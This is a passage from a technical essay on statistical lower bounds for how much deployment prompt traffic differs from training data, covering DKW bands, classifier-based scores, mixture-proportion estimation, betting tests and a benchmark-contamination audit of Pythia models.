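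The certified fraction is small at first and grows quickly with sample size. With 1,000 deployment prompts, about 11 score above the threshold. The exact lower limit on the deployment share is 0.0062, and the bound on ε is about 0.005, half the true value. The DKW bands give the same bound only with about 350,000 prompts in each sample.

This is still true when the training share is unknown. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training prompts and 11 of 1,000 deployment prompts score above the threshold. Using an exact limit for each share, with half the error probability assigned to each limit, gives a lower bound of 0.0037. The DKW allowance for these samples is 0.062, which is larger than the observed gap of 0.010.

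The drawback is that the developer has to pick the right threshold without seeing the scores. An example by Michel and Näf shows how a natural choice can fail. They draw 10,000 points from a 12-dimensional normal distribution and 10,000 from a mixture in which 1% of the points come from a shifted copy of that distribution. A random forest trained on separate data scores each point by how likely it is to come from the mixture. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, 4,879 points from the pure sample and 4,850 from the mixture score higher, so there is no sign of contamination. At a cutoff of 0.7, the counts are 13 and 75.

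Exact limits at a threshold of 0.7 give a lower bound of about 0.0037 on the fraction, and those at 0.5 give a lower bound of zero. The DKW bound is also zero, because the gap of 0.0062 is well below its allowance of 0.030. An exact bound at one threshold gives no information about the rest of the distribution.

A modest grid of thresholds recovers much of the lost coverage. Michel and colleagues place theirs at evenly spaced quantiles of the calibration scores. Each exact interval widens only slowly as more thresholds share the error probability. For the harm classifier, with the direction fixed and t on the grid, the ratio bound changes as follows:

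| Thresholds covered | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 1, exact limits | 0.085 |
| 20, exact limits | 0.074 |
| 100, exact limits | about 0.07 |
| All, one-sided DKW bands | 0.060 |

In the random-forest example, a grid of 20 values that includes 0.7 would still give a lower bound of about 0.0023. Such a grid is probably a better default for most developers than either extreme.

Another option is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and test it on the rest. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) does this to select among 24 language-model configurations by the worst tenth of their safety and quality scores. It uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration and 2,500 fresh prompts to test the floors with exact binomial probabilities.

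Shihab and colleagues also describe an older method that computes every floor from a single sample. It has an exact form and a DKW form, and they strictly prefer the exact form for deployment. With 24 candidates and δ = 0.05, the DKW form needs at least 344 scores per candidate to give a floor for the tenth percentile, while the exact form needs 59.

### Bands that narrow in the tails

A variance-adaptive band covers all thresholds but becomes narrower where the scores vary less. Meinshausen and Rice used one for their astronomical survey, with a large-sample approximation. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, proved a finite-sample version. For an accuracy parameter Δ that is not too small, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−c₁Δm),

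|F_m(t) − F(t)| ≤ sqrt( Δ · min{F(t), 1 − F(t)} )

at every t where F(t) lies between Δ and 1 − Δ. The proof also shows that no band can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Unfortunately, the theorem does not give the value of c₁ or of the constant that limits Δ, so a developer can't compute a radius from it.

There is a cruder band that one can compute. Let K(s, u) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins with heads probabilities s and u:

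K(s, u) = s log(s/u) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − u)].

For a single threshold, the Chernoff bound limits the probability that K(F_n(t), F(t)) exceeds γ in a given direction to exp(−nγ). The largest errors occur at the n observed scores, just before or just after a jump of the staircase. Adding up 2n error probabilities gives a band for all thresholds with γ = log(2n/δ)/n. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) proves the inequality that turns γ into a width. If K(s, u) ≤ γ and s is below both 1/2 and u, then

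u − s ≤ sqrt( 2γs(1 − s) ) + (1 − 2s)γ.

The table compares how far the true share of high scores could lie above the observed share s, for one sample of 10,000 scores and δ = 0.05.

| Observed share s | DKW band | Crude adaptive band | Exact limit at one fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.0063 | 0.0022 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.0029 | 0.0008 |

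The adaptive band is nearly twice as wide as the DKW band in the middle but about a fifth as wide at the edge, which makes it much better when contamination is rare. With two samples, a perfectly separating score and ε = 0.01, adaptive bands give a positive bound from about 4,800 prompts per sample, compared with 88,000 for DKW. At ε = 0.001, the required sizes are about 57,000 and 8.8 million. The required sample size grows roughly as 1/ε for adaptive bands, up to a logarithmic factor, and as 1/ε² for DKW.

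Crude adaptive bands still fail on the counts of 13 and 75 in the random-forest example, where the contaminated points are less cleanly separated. Michel and Näf report a positive result on this example using their own bound, which searches all cutoffs, though its guarantee is asymptotic.

### An audit of leaked benchmark questions

The same three researchers tested a lower bound of this type on language models in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*. An unknown fraction α of a benchmark's questions was in the model's training data. Each question gets a score between 0 and 1 based on how well the model predicts its text. Let P₀ be the distribution of outcomes for unseen questions and P₁ the distribution for seen ones. The outcomes for the whole benchmark then follow

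Q_α = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁.

The auditor compares three independent samples, as described earlier: m questions under audit, n₀ unseen ones and n₁ seen ones. Write f̄_A, f̄₀ and f̄₁ for their average scores and μ_A, μ₀ and μ₁ for the true means. By the mixture equation, μ_A − μ₀ = α(μ₁ − μ₀), so α is a ratio of two differences. Let e(n) = sqrt(log(6/δ)/(2n)) be the sampling allowance of each average, in which the 6 covers three averages with two directions each. The certificate is

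[f̄_A − f̄₀ − e(m) − e(n₀)] / [f̄₁ − f̄₀ + e(n₁) + e(n₀)],

cut off below 0 and above 1, and set to zero if the denominator isn't positive. If all three averages are within their allowances, the numerator is at most α(μ₁ − μ₀) and the denominator is at least μ₁ − μ₀. The certificate then cannot exceed α.

The main audit covered three models (Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-Neo-1.3B) and two kinds of text (news and Wikipedia). For each of the six combinations, the researchers mixed test sets with a known α from 1,600 seen and 1,600 unseen items. With 512 items under audit and δ = 0.05, the certificate was zero every time in all six, which is the only reason it never exceeded the true value.

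Mean scores on seen and unseen items differed by 0.11 to 0.26, so at α = 0.2 the audited average rises by at most 0.052. The certificate is zero because this rise is smaller than the total allowance of 0.166, which is 0.068 for the 512 audited items plus 0.098 for the protocol's 250 clean ones. With the largest measured difference, the certificate would stay at zero until about 64% of the items had leaked, and with the smallest it would stay at zero at any level of leakage.

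With m = n₀, each group needs 2 log(6/δ)/[α(μ₁ − μ₀)]² items for the expected rise to equal the allowances. This is about 3,500 for α = 0.2 and a difference of 0.26, and about 79,000 for α = 0.1 and a difference of 0.11. Few benchmarks are that large. With only 250 clean items, the certificate could not detect a fraction below 0.17 however many items were audited, even with a difference of 0.58, the most favorable value the researchers consider.

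The formula is the same as the KS version's, but with a 6 in place of the 4 and a difference in means in place of the KS distance. For scores between 0 and 1, the difference in means never exceeds the KS distance. The KS version would therefore have become positive with no more items than the certificate needed, and without examples of seen questions. But those examples let the auditor correct for overlap, so the certificate approaches α itself in large samples.

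A significance test on the same kind of scores was much better at detecting leakage. In one Pythia-1.4B audit with 512 items, the test had 80% power to detect a leaked fraction of about 0.2, while the certificate could not have detected a fraction below 0.29 even under the most favorable assumption.

The six combinations also have a flaw that no bound could fix, because the seen and unseen items came from different text collections. A classifier given only the text, without any output from the model, told them apart with an AUC of about 0.95, so the score differences may reflect content as much as memory.

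In cleaner experiments, the researchers split one collection at random and trained models on half of it. On Wikipedia text, the difference in means was 0.34 to 0.42, and certifying α = 0.1 would take about 5,600 to 8,400 items per group. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the same certification would take about 41,000 to 145,000. With 100 items, the certificate was again always zero.

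The audit also found that a standard sample-size formula, based on the normal approximation, underestimated the number of items a test needed for 80% power. In all nine experiments that passed the validity checks, actual power at the predicted size was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the actual test on calibration data worked better. Power was 78.5% to 92% in the eight experiments where this method recommended a size, and in the ninth it gave no recommendation. A developer planning a shift measurement would benefit from simulating the whole procedure too.

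### What no method can detect

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* proves a limit on the power of every contamination test, which also limits how much of this slack a better method could remove. If L is a valid lower bound, then reporting contamination whenever L > 0 is a test with a false-alarm rate of at most δ. The limit on power therefore also limits how often any valid lower bound can be positive.

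In the notation for deployment data, the theorem uses the chi-square divergence between R and P,

ρ² = E_P[ (dR/dP − 1)² ],

which measures how unusual foreign inputs would be under P. The density ratio of Q to P is 1 + ε(dR/dP − 1), and the average of its square under P is 1 + ε²ρ². For m independent draws these averages multiply, which gives (1 + ε²ρ²)^m. It follows that the total variation distance between m draws from Q and m draws from P is at most half the square root of (1 + ε²ρ²)^m − 1. No test can have power above its false-alarm rate plus this distance, so

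power ≤ δ + ½ sqrt( (1 + ε²ρ²)^m − 1 ).

The result depends essentially on the product ερ√m (αρ√m in the audit's notation). If the product is close to zero, no test does much better than raising alarms at random. With δ = 0.05, 80% power requires m to be at least about 1.18/(ερ)² when ερ is small. In large samples, a test built with P and R both known reaches this power when m is about 6.2/(ερ)², so the lower limit on m has the right order of magnitude.

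In the earlier example of normal scores with μ = 2 and ε = 0.01, ρ² = e⁴ − 1 ≈ 54. The first three rows of the next table are for 80% power, and the last two give the sample size at which the expected gap equals the DKW allowance.

| Procedure | Deployment prompts |
|---|---|
| Minimum for any test | 220 |
| Best test if F and H are known, by normal approximation | about 1,200 |
| Exact binomial test of the share above 3, with F known | about 5,000 |
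| One-sided DKW band, with F known | 32,000 |
| Two DKW bands | 188,000, and as many training prompts |

The threshold of 3 is far above 1, where the gap between F and G is largest. Only 16% of foreign prompts score above 3, but so few training prompts do that the surplus is easy to detect. The best test weighs every score by its density ratio, which learned scores are meant to approximate.

The limit is weak when ρ is very large, as with foreign inputs that P almost never produces. For inputs that P cannot produce at all, ρ is infinite and a single example proves contamination. The binding limit is then the simpler requirement that the sample contain at least one foreign input. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this means no test reaches 80% power with fewer than 138 prompts. The exact binomial test needs 355 prompts, which is within a factor of 2.6 of the best possible, while two DKW bands need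 several hundred times the minimum.

DKW is much closer to the limit for a broad change in the mix of familiar prompts. For example, one of two groups might fall from 50% to 49% of the traffic, with a score that separates the groups perfectly. Michel and Näf prove that in examples of this type, the smallest detectable change shrinks only like one over the square root of the sample size, even with the best threshold. With F known, a one-point change typically gives a positive bound after about 6,800 deployment prompts using a normal approximation at that threshold, and after 15,000 using the one-sided DKW band. Better methods could reduce the number of prompts a developer needs by roughly half here, compared with more than 99% for a rare and distinctive attack.

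Inouzhe proves more generally that, for total variation, no valid lower bound approaches the true distance at a fixed rate for all pairs P and Q. If a sufficiently smooth function can separate the parts that P and Q don't share, the best possible error is of order one over the square root of the smaller sample size. When the unshared parts touch, as they do for most continuous distributions, convergence can be slower, and its rate depends on the shift, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

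## Bounds that learn the score from data

In the harm-classifier example, most of the shortfall came from overlap, because many jailbreaks scored as low as ordinary prompts. A better score could reduce that overlap, but more data would not. A classifier trained to tell training prompts from deployment prompts also gives each prompt one number, so the bound for a fixed score applies to its output. Lin (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, describes the general approach of training a classifier on the two samples and then applying a one-dimensional method from multiple testing to its output.

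### The best score

An event A shows that ε_min is at least 1 − Q(A)/P(A), so a useful threshold collects inputs that are common in training and rare in deployment. The density ratio dQ/dP does this better than any other score. Let A be the event that the ratio is at most c, and let B be any event with the same probability under P. The part of B outside A then has the same probability under P as the part of A outside B. The ratio is above c on the first part and at most c on the second, so

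Q(B outside A) ≥ c · P(B outside A) = c · P(A outside B) ≥ Q(A outside B),

and therefore Q(B) ≥ Q(A). For a given share of the training data, no event is rarer in deployment than the one that collects the lowest density ratios. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from the theory of testing. Total variation distance needs only one threshold on the ratio, at 1, which separates the inputs that are rarer in deployment from those that are more common.

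The gain can be large. In the example of two groups that move from 50/50 to 90/10, a harm score that can't tell the groups apart yields a bound of zero in almost every sample. With 10,000 training and 2,000 deployment prompts, a score that separates the groups yields

1 − (0.10 + 0.0331)/(0.50 − 0.0148) = 0.73,

compared with a true ε_min of 0.80.

Nobody knows the density ratio for text, but a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart approximates a rescaled version of it. Michel and Näf use g/(f + g), where f and g are the densities of P and Q. This is the probability that an input comes from Q if both sources are equally likely. Poor calibration does not weaken the bound as long as the classifier's probabilities rank the prompts correctly.

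### Separate data for the score

The bound can be invalid if a classifier scores the same data it was fitted to, as Leong's regression showed. In the extreme case, the classifier memorizes the data and gives every training prompt a score of 0 and every deployment prompt a score of 1. At a threshold of 0, F_n is then 1 and G_m is 0. With 10,000 training prompts and 2,000 deployment prompts, the ratio version of the bound is 1 − 0.0331/0.9852 = 0.97, even if P = Q.

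The bound becomes valid again if the developer splits each sample at random, trains the classifier on one part and computes the bound on the other. Given the first part, the score is a fixed function, and the remaining prompts are still independent draws from P and Q. The bound therefore exceeds ε with probability at most δ whatever the first part contains, and so with probability at most δ overall. This holds even if the classifier is poor, although the bound will then be low.

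Learning a score from part of the data leaves a smaller test sample. Splitting both samples in half raises the total DKW allowance in the harm-classifier example from 0.048 to 0.068. If the learned score had the same shares below its threshold as the harm score, 95% and 85%, the bound would fall from 0.056 to 0.035. Learning a score improves the bound only if it widens the gap between the two shares by more than the split increases the allowance.

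Prompts that depend on each other should also stay on the same side of the split, or the test part will not be independent of the training part. Michel and Näf faced this problem when they compared daily weather records from before and after January 1999. They cut the whole period into four consecutive blocks, trained on the middle two and tested on the outer two, so that few test days were close to a training day. For chat traffic, the equivalent is to assign each user or conversation entirely to one part.

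### Best Bin Estimation

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies data in which some examples are labeled positive and the rest are an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives. The positives correspond to training prompts and the unlabeled examples to deployment prompts. The paper's α is the share of positives in the mixture, so it equals 1 − ε.

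Their classifier gives high scores to inputs that look like training data, the reverse of the density ratio. For a cutoff c, let a(c) be the share of held-out training prompts that score at or above c, and b(c) the same share for held-out deployment prompts. If h(c) is the share for foreign prompts, then apart from sampling error

b(c)/a(c) = (1 − ε) + ε · h(c)/a(c).

The ratio is never below 1 − ε, and it equals 1 − ε at a cutoff that no foreign prompt reaches. The method, Best Bin Estimation, looks for such a cutoff:

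1. Split both samples and train the classifier on one part.
2. Score the held-out prompts and compute a(c) and b(c) at every cutoff.
3. Choose the cutoff that minimizes b(c)/a(c) + (1 + γ)(r_n + r_m)/a(c), where r_n and r_m are the DKW radii for the held-out samples and γ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments.
4. Report b(c)/a(c) at the chosen cutoff as the estimate of 1 − ε.

The second term in step 3 penalizes cutoffs that few training prompts reach. Without it, the procedure would estimate 100% contamination whenever the highest score belongs to a training prompt, because at that score a(c) is 1/n and b(c) is zero. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses Best Bin Estimation to estimate how common one class is, but its short summary of the method omits the penalty, so code that followed the summary literally would have this problem.

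Best Bin Estimation gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound, because step 4 drops the allowance used in step 3. If P = Q and the two held-out samples have equal size, the lowest score belongs to a deployment prompt half the time. A cutoff just above that score has a(c) = 1 and b(c) slightly below 1, so it beats the cutoff that includes everything. Any cutoff that beats the all-inclusive one has b(c) below a(c), which makes the estimate of ε positive. The estimate therefore exceeds the true value of zero at least half the time, whereas a valid bound could do so at most 5% of the time.

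Garg and colleagues prove that the error shrinks like one over the square root of the smaller sample size, but their theorem does not specify the constant. Their proof implies a constant of about 400 for errors that overstate ε. With 10,000 and 2,000 held-out prompts, the bound would allow an error of more than 40 in ε, which lies between 0 and 1.

Fortunately, the same calculation contains a usable guarantee. One of their lemmas states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed ratio differs from the true ratio ρ(c) by at most [r_m + ρ(c) r_n]/a(c) at every cutoff. Solving for ρ(c) gives

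ρ(c) ≤ [b(c) + r_m]/[a(c) − r_n],

provided that a(c) exceeds r_n. One minus the right side is exactly the ratio version of the lower bound on ε. A developer can thus run the first three steps and report both numbers. At the harm classifier's threshold, they would be an estimate of 0.105 and a bound of 0.056.

The estimate approaches the true ε only if some range of high scores contains only training prompts, which Garg and colleagues call a pure positive bin. A classifier can meet this condition without ranking every point correctly. In a two-dimensional example, they draw positives and negatives from two separate triangles and train a linear classifier to tell positives from the unlabeled mixture. The fitted line is tilted, so it ranks many points in the wrong order, but its highest scores still belong only to positives. No classifier can create a pure bin if foreign prompts occur everywhere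 that training prompts do. Zhu and colleagues include this method among those that are biased when irreducibility fails.

In experiments with a true share of one half, the average error was 0.011 on film reviews and 0.091 on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 images. These figures overstate the method's accuracy in practice, because the researchers chose the best moment to stop training using labels that a user would not have. With longer training, the classifier memorizes the unlabeled positives and confidently scores them as negatives.

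The remedy alternates between two steps. The first estimates the share of positives from held-out data. The second discards that share of the unlabeled training examples, removing those that look most positive, and trains the classifier on the rest. This cut the error on the images from 0.091 to 0.026 with one network, but raised it from 0.177 to 0.225 with a simpler one. Because the held-out data now influence the classifier, a guaranteed bound would need a third subset of the data that neither step has used.

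The experiments also show that caution makes a best guess less accurate. An older heuristic by Clayton Scott puts confidence limits in both the numerator and the denominator, much as the ratio version does. Its average error was 0.037 on images of the digits 1 and 7, compared with 0.008 for Best Bin Estimation.

### Total variation from a classifier's accuracy

Michel and Näf bound the total variation distance from below, and therefore ε as well. Their simpler bound uses a classifier's accuracy. If it correctly labels a share A₀ of inputs from P and a share A₁ of inputs from Q, then

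TV(P, Q) ≥ A₀ + A₁ − 1,

with equality for the ideal score g/(f + g) and a cutoff of 1/2. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70% of 5,000 held-out training prompts and 55% of 1,000 held-out deployment prompts. The gap is 0.25. The normal approximation subtracts 0.028 from it, for a bound of 0.22, and two DKW bands subtract 0.068, for a bound of 0.18.

When the classifier learns from samples of unequal size, the right cutoff is the deployment share of the data. With five times as many training prompts as deployment prompts, that share is 1/6. If the cutoff were 1/2, a well-calibrated classifier would flag only prompts that are more than five times as common in deployment as in training.

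The normal approximation can also fail. Michel and Näf construct a case in which P = Q but almost every score falls on one side of the cutoff. When each sample averages only 0.18 scores on the other side, the bound is wrongly positive about 14% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%.

Their adaptive bound avoids both problems by searching all cutoffs. It sorts the held-out scores of both samples together, from the most training-like to the most deployment-like, and counts the training prompts among the first z for every z. It then asks how high these counts could be if the total variation distance were some candidate value λ:

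1. P and Q then share a common part of weight 1 − λ. A prompt from outside the common part is a "witness" to the difference. The number of witnesses in each sample is binomial, and the method takes an upper limit for each, with error probability δ/3.
2. In the worst case, the training witnesses come first in the sorted list and the deployment witnesses come last.
3. The other prompts all come from the common part, so their order is random, as if someone drew them from an urn without replacement. A band around the expected count covers this randomness at every z, with error probability δ/3.
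4. Together, these limits give a ceiling on the count at every z. The bound is the smallest λ whose ceiling the observed counts never exceed.

In the earlier example with 1% contamination in 12 dimensions, the true distance is about 0.0097 and the adaptive bound is 0.0022. The band in step 3 narrows at both ends of the list, where a rare and distinctive source appears. Michel and Näf prove that, up to a constant factor, the adaptive bound can detect differences as small as a bound given the best cutoff in advance can. Their formula for the band is a large-sample approximation, so they suggest simulating the urn instead for small samples.

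### Trimming both samples

This framework still leaves the choice of classifier open. Inouzhe derives a particular function from the data and recomputes it for each candidate contamination level. He calls this level α, but his α is the total variation distance, not ε_min.

The method treats total variation as the smallest fraction that must be removed from each distribution to make the remainders match. Suppose training prompts are 60% code, 30% recipes and 10% chemistry, and deployment prompts are 15% code, 35% recipes and 50% chemistry. Removing 45 points of code from training, and 5 points of recipes and 40 of chemistry from deployment, leaves both with 15 points of code, 30 of recipes and 10 of chemistry. No smaller equal removal works, so the total variation distance is 0.45. For the same prompts, ε_min is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75.

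An α-trimming of P is any distribution obtained by removing at most a fraction α of P's mass and rescaling the rest. To certify a distance above α, one has to show that P and Q have no α-trimming in common.

A kernel, which is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are, makes this computable. One example is the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖/σ), which could compare prompts through their embedding vectors. The kernel represents each distribution as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the trimmings of a distribution fill a convex region around its point. The regions of P and Q grow with α and first touch when α equals the total variation distance.

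For the samples, an optimization program finds the two closest points of these regions. It gives each training prompt Xᵢ a weight wᵢ and each deployment prompt Yⱼ a weight vⱼ, and no weight may exceed its original value divided by 1 − α. The difference between the closest points is the *witness*,

d(x) = Σ wᵢ k(Xᵢ, x) − Σ vⱼ k(Yⱼ, x).

It is high for inputs that resemble the remaining training prompts more than the remaining deployment prompts.

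Two cut points turn the witness into a bounded score. A fraction α of the training prompts lie above the upper cut, and a fraction α of the deployment prompts lie below the lower cut. The *ramp* ψ is 0 below the lower cut, rises linearly between the cuts, and is 1 above the upper cut. If the lower cut isn't below the upper one, there is no ramp, and the method doesn't use that fit.

### Betting on held-out pairs

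The averages of ψ under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q), so a difference above α on fresh data is evidence that the distance is above α. Inouzhe measures this evidence with a betting game:

1. Put each sample in random order and cut it into a first quarter, a second quarter and a final half.
2. Fit a ramp on the first quarter and use it on the second. Then refit on the first two quarters and use the new ramp on the final half.
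3. Pair each held-out training prompt X with a deployment prompt Y, and compute Z = ψ(X) − ψ(Y). If one sample is larger, pair each prompt from the smaller one with a block from the larger and average ψ over the block.
4. Start with a wealth of 1. At each pair, choose a stake λ from earlier data only and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − α).
5. Conclude that TV(P, Q) > α if the wealth ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

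With α = 0.10 and a stake of 0.3, a pair with Z = 0.7 multiplies the wealth by 1.18, and a pair with Z = −0.2 multiplies it by 0.91. If the true distance is at most α, no bet has a positive expected gain, however the ramp was fitted. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a one in twenty chance of ever growing twentyfold. The harm-classifier samples would give about 1,500 bets, each pairing one deployment prompt with a block of five training prompts.

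To get a lower bound, the developer fixes a grid of levels such as 0, 0.05 and 0.10, tests them in increasing order, and stops at the first level that the test fails to reject. The bound is the last level rejected. It can be too large only if the test wrongly rejects the first grid level at or above the true distance, because the procedure must reject that level before testing any higher one. A single error probability δ therefore covers the whole grid. If the developer jumped around the grid to save time, the procedure could test several true hypotheses, and the overall error probability could exceed δ. The developer also fixes the number of bets in advance, so they can't keep adding prompts until the wealth reaches 20.

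Refitting the witness at every level matters in theory. Inouzhe constructs two distributions at distance 0.6 for which a witness fitted once, without trimming, can never certify more than 0.4. In his simulations, however, the choice of cut points mattered more. With a Gaussian kernel, an untrimmed witness recovered a median of 0.22 of the true level with fixed cuts and 0.35 with cuts at the tested level, while full refitting recovered 0.31.

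### Simulations and patient records

The simulations cover 19 designs with a known total variation distance, with 200 datasets for each design and sample size. The betting test and the lower bound were valid throughout. When Inouzhe tested the true level, the test wrongly rejected it in 17 of 3,800 datasets, and the bound exceeded the true value in at most 1% of the datasets of any design.

The next table gives the number of observations per sample that each of four methods needs to detect a difference with 80% power, for five of the designs. The worst-case threshold method compares the trimmed samples directly, so it doesn't need to split the data, and its cutoff comes from formulas that hold for every pair of distributions. The methods in the last two columns bet on the labels of a classifier trained once on half the data.

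| Design | True distance | Split-sample kernel bound | Worst-case threshold | Gradient boosting | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted normals, 2 dimensions | 0.2 | 160 | 620 | 720 | 280 |
| Small shift in each of 100 dimensions | 0.2 | 380 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 690 |
| Curves with a narrow bump | 0.2 | 1,200 | 11,000 | 1,100 | 420 |
| One correlation reversed, 50 dimensions | 0.2 | over 12,800 | over 12,800 | 5,200 | over 12,800 |
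| Rapidly oscillating density, 1 dimension | 0.5 | over 12,800 | over 12,800 | 720 | over 12,800 |

Where both sample sizes were measurable, the worst-case threshold needed 3.9 to 29 times as many observations as the split-sample bound, with a median of 9. Setting aside part of the sample to learn a good function adds far fewer observations to the number needed than guarding against every possible pair of distributions does.

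Detecting a difference is easier than certifying its size. With 800 observations per sample in most designs, the split-sample bound recovered a median 0.38 of the true distance. An oracle that placed the same bets using the true densities recovered 0.65. The oracle fell short partly because the highest grid level below the true distance was 7/8 of it, and partly because the bets need many pairs when the tested level is close to the true distance. The split-sample bound rose from 0.08 of the oracle's bound with 100 observations to 0.62 with 800, so learning the function is the main difficulty in small samples.

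Classifiers did better when their form suited the difference between the distributions. The kernel barely detects a reversed correlation or a fast oscillation, but gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, can find both. When classifiers could refit on the same batches as the ramp, tuned logistic regression recovered more than the kernel bound in 9 designs and less in 6, and tuned gradient boosting recovered more in 7. Logistic regression gained mostly where a flat boundary separates the inputs more common in one distribution from those more common in the other.

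Any function fitted on earlier data keeps the bets valid, so a developer with a good text classifier can use it in place of the ramp. Betting on the classifier's labels works better than betting on its probabilities. With logistic regression, labels recovered a median of 0.35 and probabilities 0.15, because probabilities stay close to 1/2 for inputs that both distributions share.

Inouzhe also applied the method to 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had received a heart catheter. With 95% confidence, the distributions of 45 baseline characteristics in the two groups are more than 0.35 apart in total variation. Making these distributions match by removing the same fraction of patients from each group would therefore require removing more than 35% of each. With the worst-case threshold, the method gave no lower bound above zero. A statistical model of who receives a catheter gave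 an estimated distance of 0.42, but that estimate has no guarantee.

The result from a single random split depends on chance, so he repeated the analysis with eight splits and reported the smallest bound. The smallest bound is still valid, because it exceeds the true value only if all eight do, but the largest would not be. On the patient data, all eight splits gave a bound of 0.35.

### When a KS bound is enough

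Learning a function helps less when the data are already one-dimensional. Inouzhe notes that if the densities of P and Q cross only once, a one-sided KS bound approaches the total variation distance at the best possible rate. For his own bound with the Laplace kernel, he proves the same rate only up to logarithmic factors and under an extra condition on the density ratio. He writes that this theorem is no reason to prefer his method for one-dimensional data.

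The rate leaves out constant factors, though. In two simulated cases with single crossings and up to 51,200 observations per sample, both errors shrank at about the same speed, but the kernel bound's error was smaller by factors of 1.7 and 1.3. L_KS, which subtracts two DKW radii, never exceeded the better of two kernel bounds in 24 one-dimensional comparisons, including some where the densities cross many times.

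An ideal learned score always satisfies the single-crossing condition, because the ratio of its two densities rises with the score. A developer who has trained a good classifier can therefore apply the ordinary KS bound to its held-out scores, and using thresholds loses none of the total variation distance. The bound falls short of that distance only because of the sampling allowance and whatever the classifier failed to learn.

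### Betting on the contamination fraction

A bound on total variation can be far below ε_min. For example, when the proportions of two groups change from 50/50 to 90/10, the total variation distance is half of ε_min.

Inouzhe outlines an extension in which the two distributions lose different fractions. If P loses nothing and Q loses a fraction ε, the remainders can match exactly when Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A) for every event A, which is the contamination model. The bets then use

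Z = (1 − ε)ψ(X) − ψ(Y),

whose average is at most zero whenever the candidate ε is at least ε_min. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + λZ, and the best ψ equals 1 where dQ/dP is below 1 − ε and 0 elsewhere. In the example, this ψ picks out the group that shrank, and the average bet is 0.5(1 − ε) − 0.1. That is positive for every candidate below 0.80, so with enough data the bets can certify levels up to ε_min itself. Inouzhe proves his convergence rates only for equal fractions, but validity doesn't depend on them.

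## Why there is no matching upper bound, and what the lower bound can be used for

With a lower bound of 0.056, the true contamination fraction could be 0.06, 0.18 or 1. A developer who wants to tell a regulator that the traffic has barely changed needs the opposite kind of number, an upper confidence bound U with

Pr(ε_min ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ

for every pair P and Q. A procedure that always reports U = 1 meets this condition, and no valid procedure can do usefully better.

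### Why no sample can show that the fraction is small

Blanchard and colleagues proved this in 2010 by removing an event of tiny probability from the training distribution. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up one in a million training prompts, and Q′ is the training distribution P without it. Then ε_min between P and Q′ is 1, because any positive weight on P would give the removed prompts positive probability. At δ = 0.05, a valid U must therefore equal 1 at least 95% of the time on samples from P and Q′. But 2,000 draws from P contain none of these prompts with probability 0.998, so samples of that size from P and Q′ are nearly indistinguishable. U must therefore equal 1 at least 94.8% of the time even when the deployment and training distributions are the same (Q = P). Choosing a rarer kind of prompt brings this figure as close to 95% as we like.

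The total variation distance between P and Q′ is only one in a million, so one might hope to bound that distance instead. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, rule this out whenever no single value has positive probability under both P and Q. Their proof is short:

1. Draw N points from P, and let P_N be the distribution that picks one of these points at random.
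2. P_N gives the N points probability 1 and Q gives them probability 0, so the total variation distance between P_N and Q is 1. On samples from P_N and Q, a valid U must equal 1 with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. A sample of n draws from P_N looks like n draws from P unless some point comes up twice. The chance of that is at most n(n − 1)/(2N), which is 0.00005 for n = 10,000 and N = 10¹².
4. On samples from P and Q, U must therefore equal 1 with probability at least 1 − δ − n(n − 1)/(2N). Since N can be as large as we like, the last term disappears.

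The result holds for one-dimensional data, for any sample size, and when P = Q. Ignoring the data and reporting 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise would give an equally good upper bound.

Inouzhe proves the same for distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose densities never exceed 2, so the problem isn't limited to distributions on a finite set of points. For example, we can cut the interval into a huge number of tiny cells and group neighboring cells into pairs. For each pair, we toss a coin to decide which cell goes to P and which to Q, and each distribution has density 2 on its own cells. P and Q then never overlap, so their distance is 1. But unless two draws land in the same pair of cells, the samples give no evidence that P and Q aren't both uniform.

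Text is discrete, so P and Q can share exact prompts. If "hi" makes up 2% of the traffic under both, their total variation distance is at most 0.98. Shared prompts give only weak upper bounds like this one, because most prompts are unique. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, for data with K possible values, distinguishing a distance of zero from a fixed positive distance takes on the order of K^(2/3) observations in the worst case. Ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words already give K = 10⁴⁰. Shared prompts don't help to bound ε_min from above, because some possible prompt is always rare enough to disappear without being detected.

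Estimates of the fraction have the same problem. Blanchard and colleagues show that for any estimator and any sample sizes, the average error is at least about 1/6 for some distributions. An error limit known to hold for all distributions would give an upper bound when added to the estimate.

This argument does not apply to lower bounds, because one event whose probability differs under P and Q is enough to show that the two distributions differ. To show that they are close, a developer would have to rule out a difference on every event, including those too rare or too irregular to appear in the samples.

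### The KS distance has an upper bound

Thresholds on a single score are a small enough class of events to check completely. The two DKW bands limit how far the true gap can exceed the observed one, so with probability at least 1 − δ

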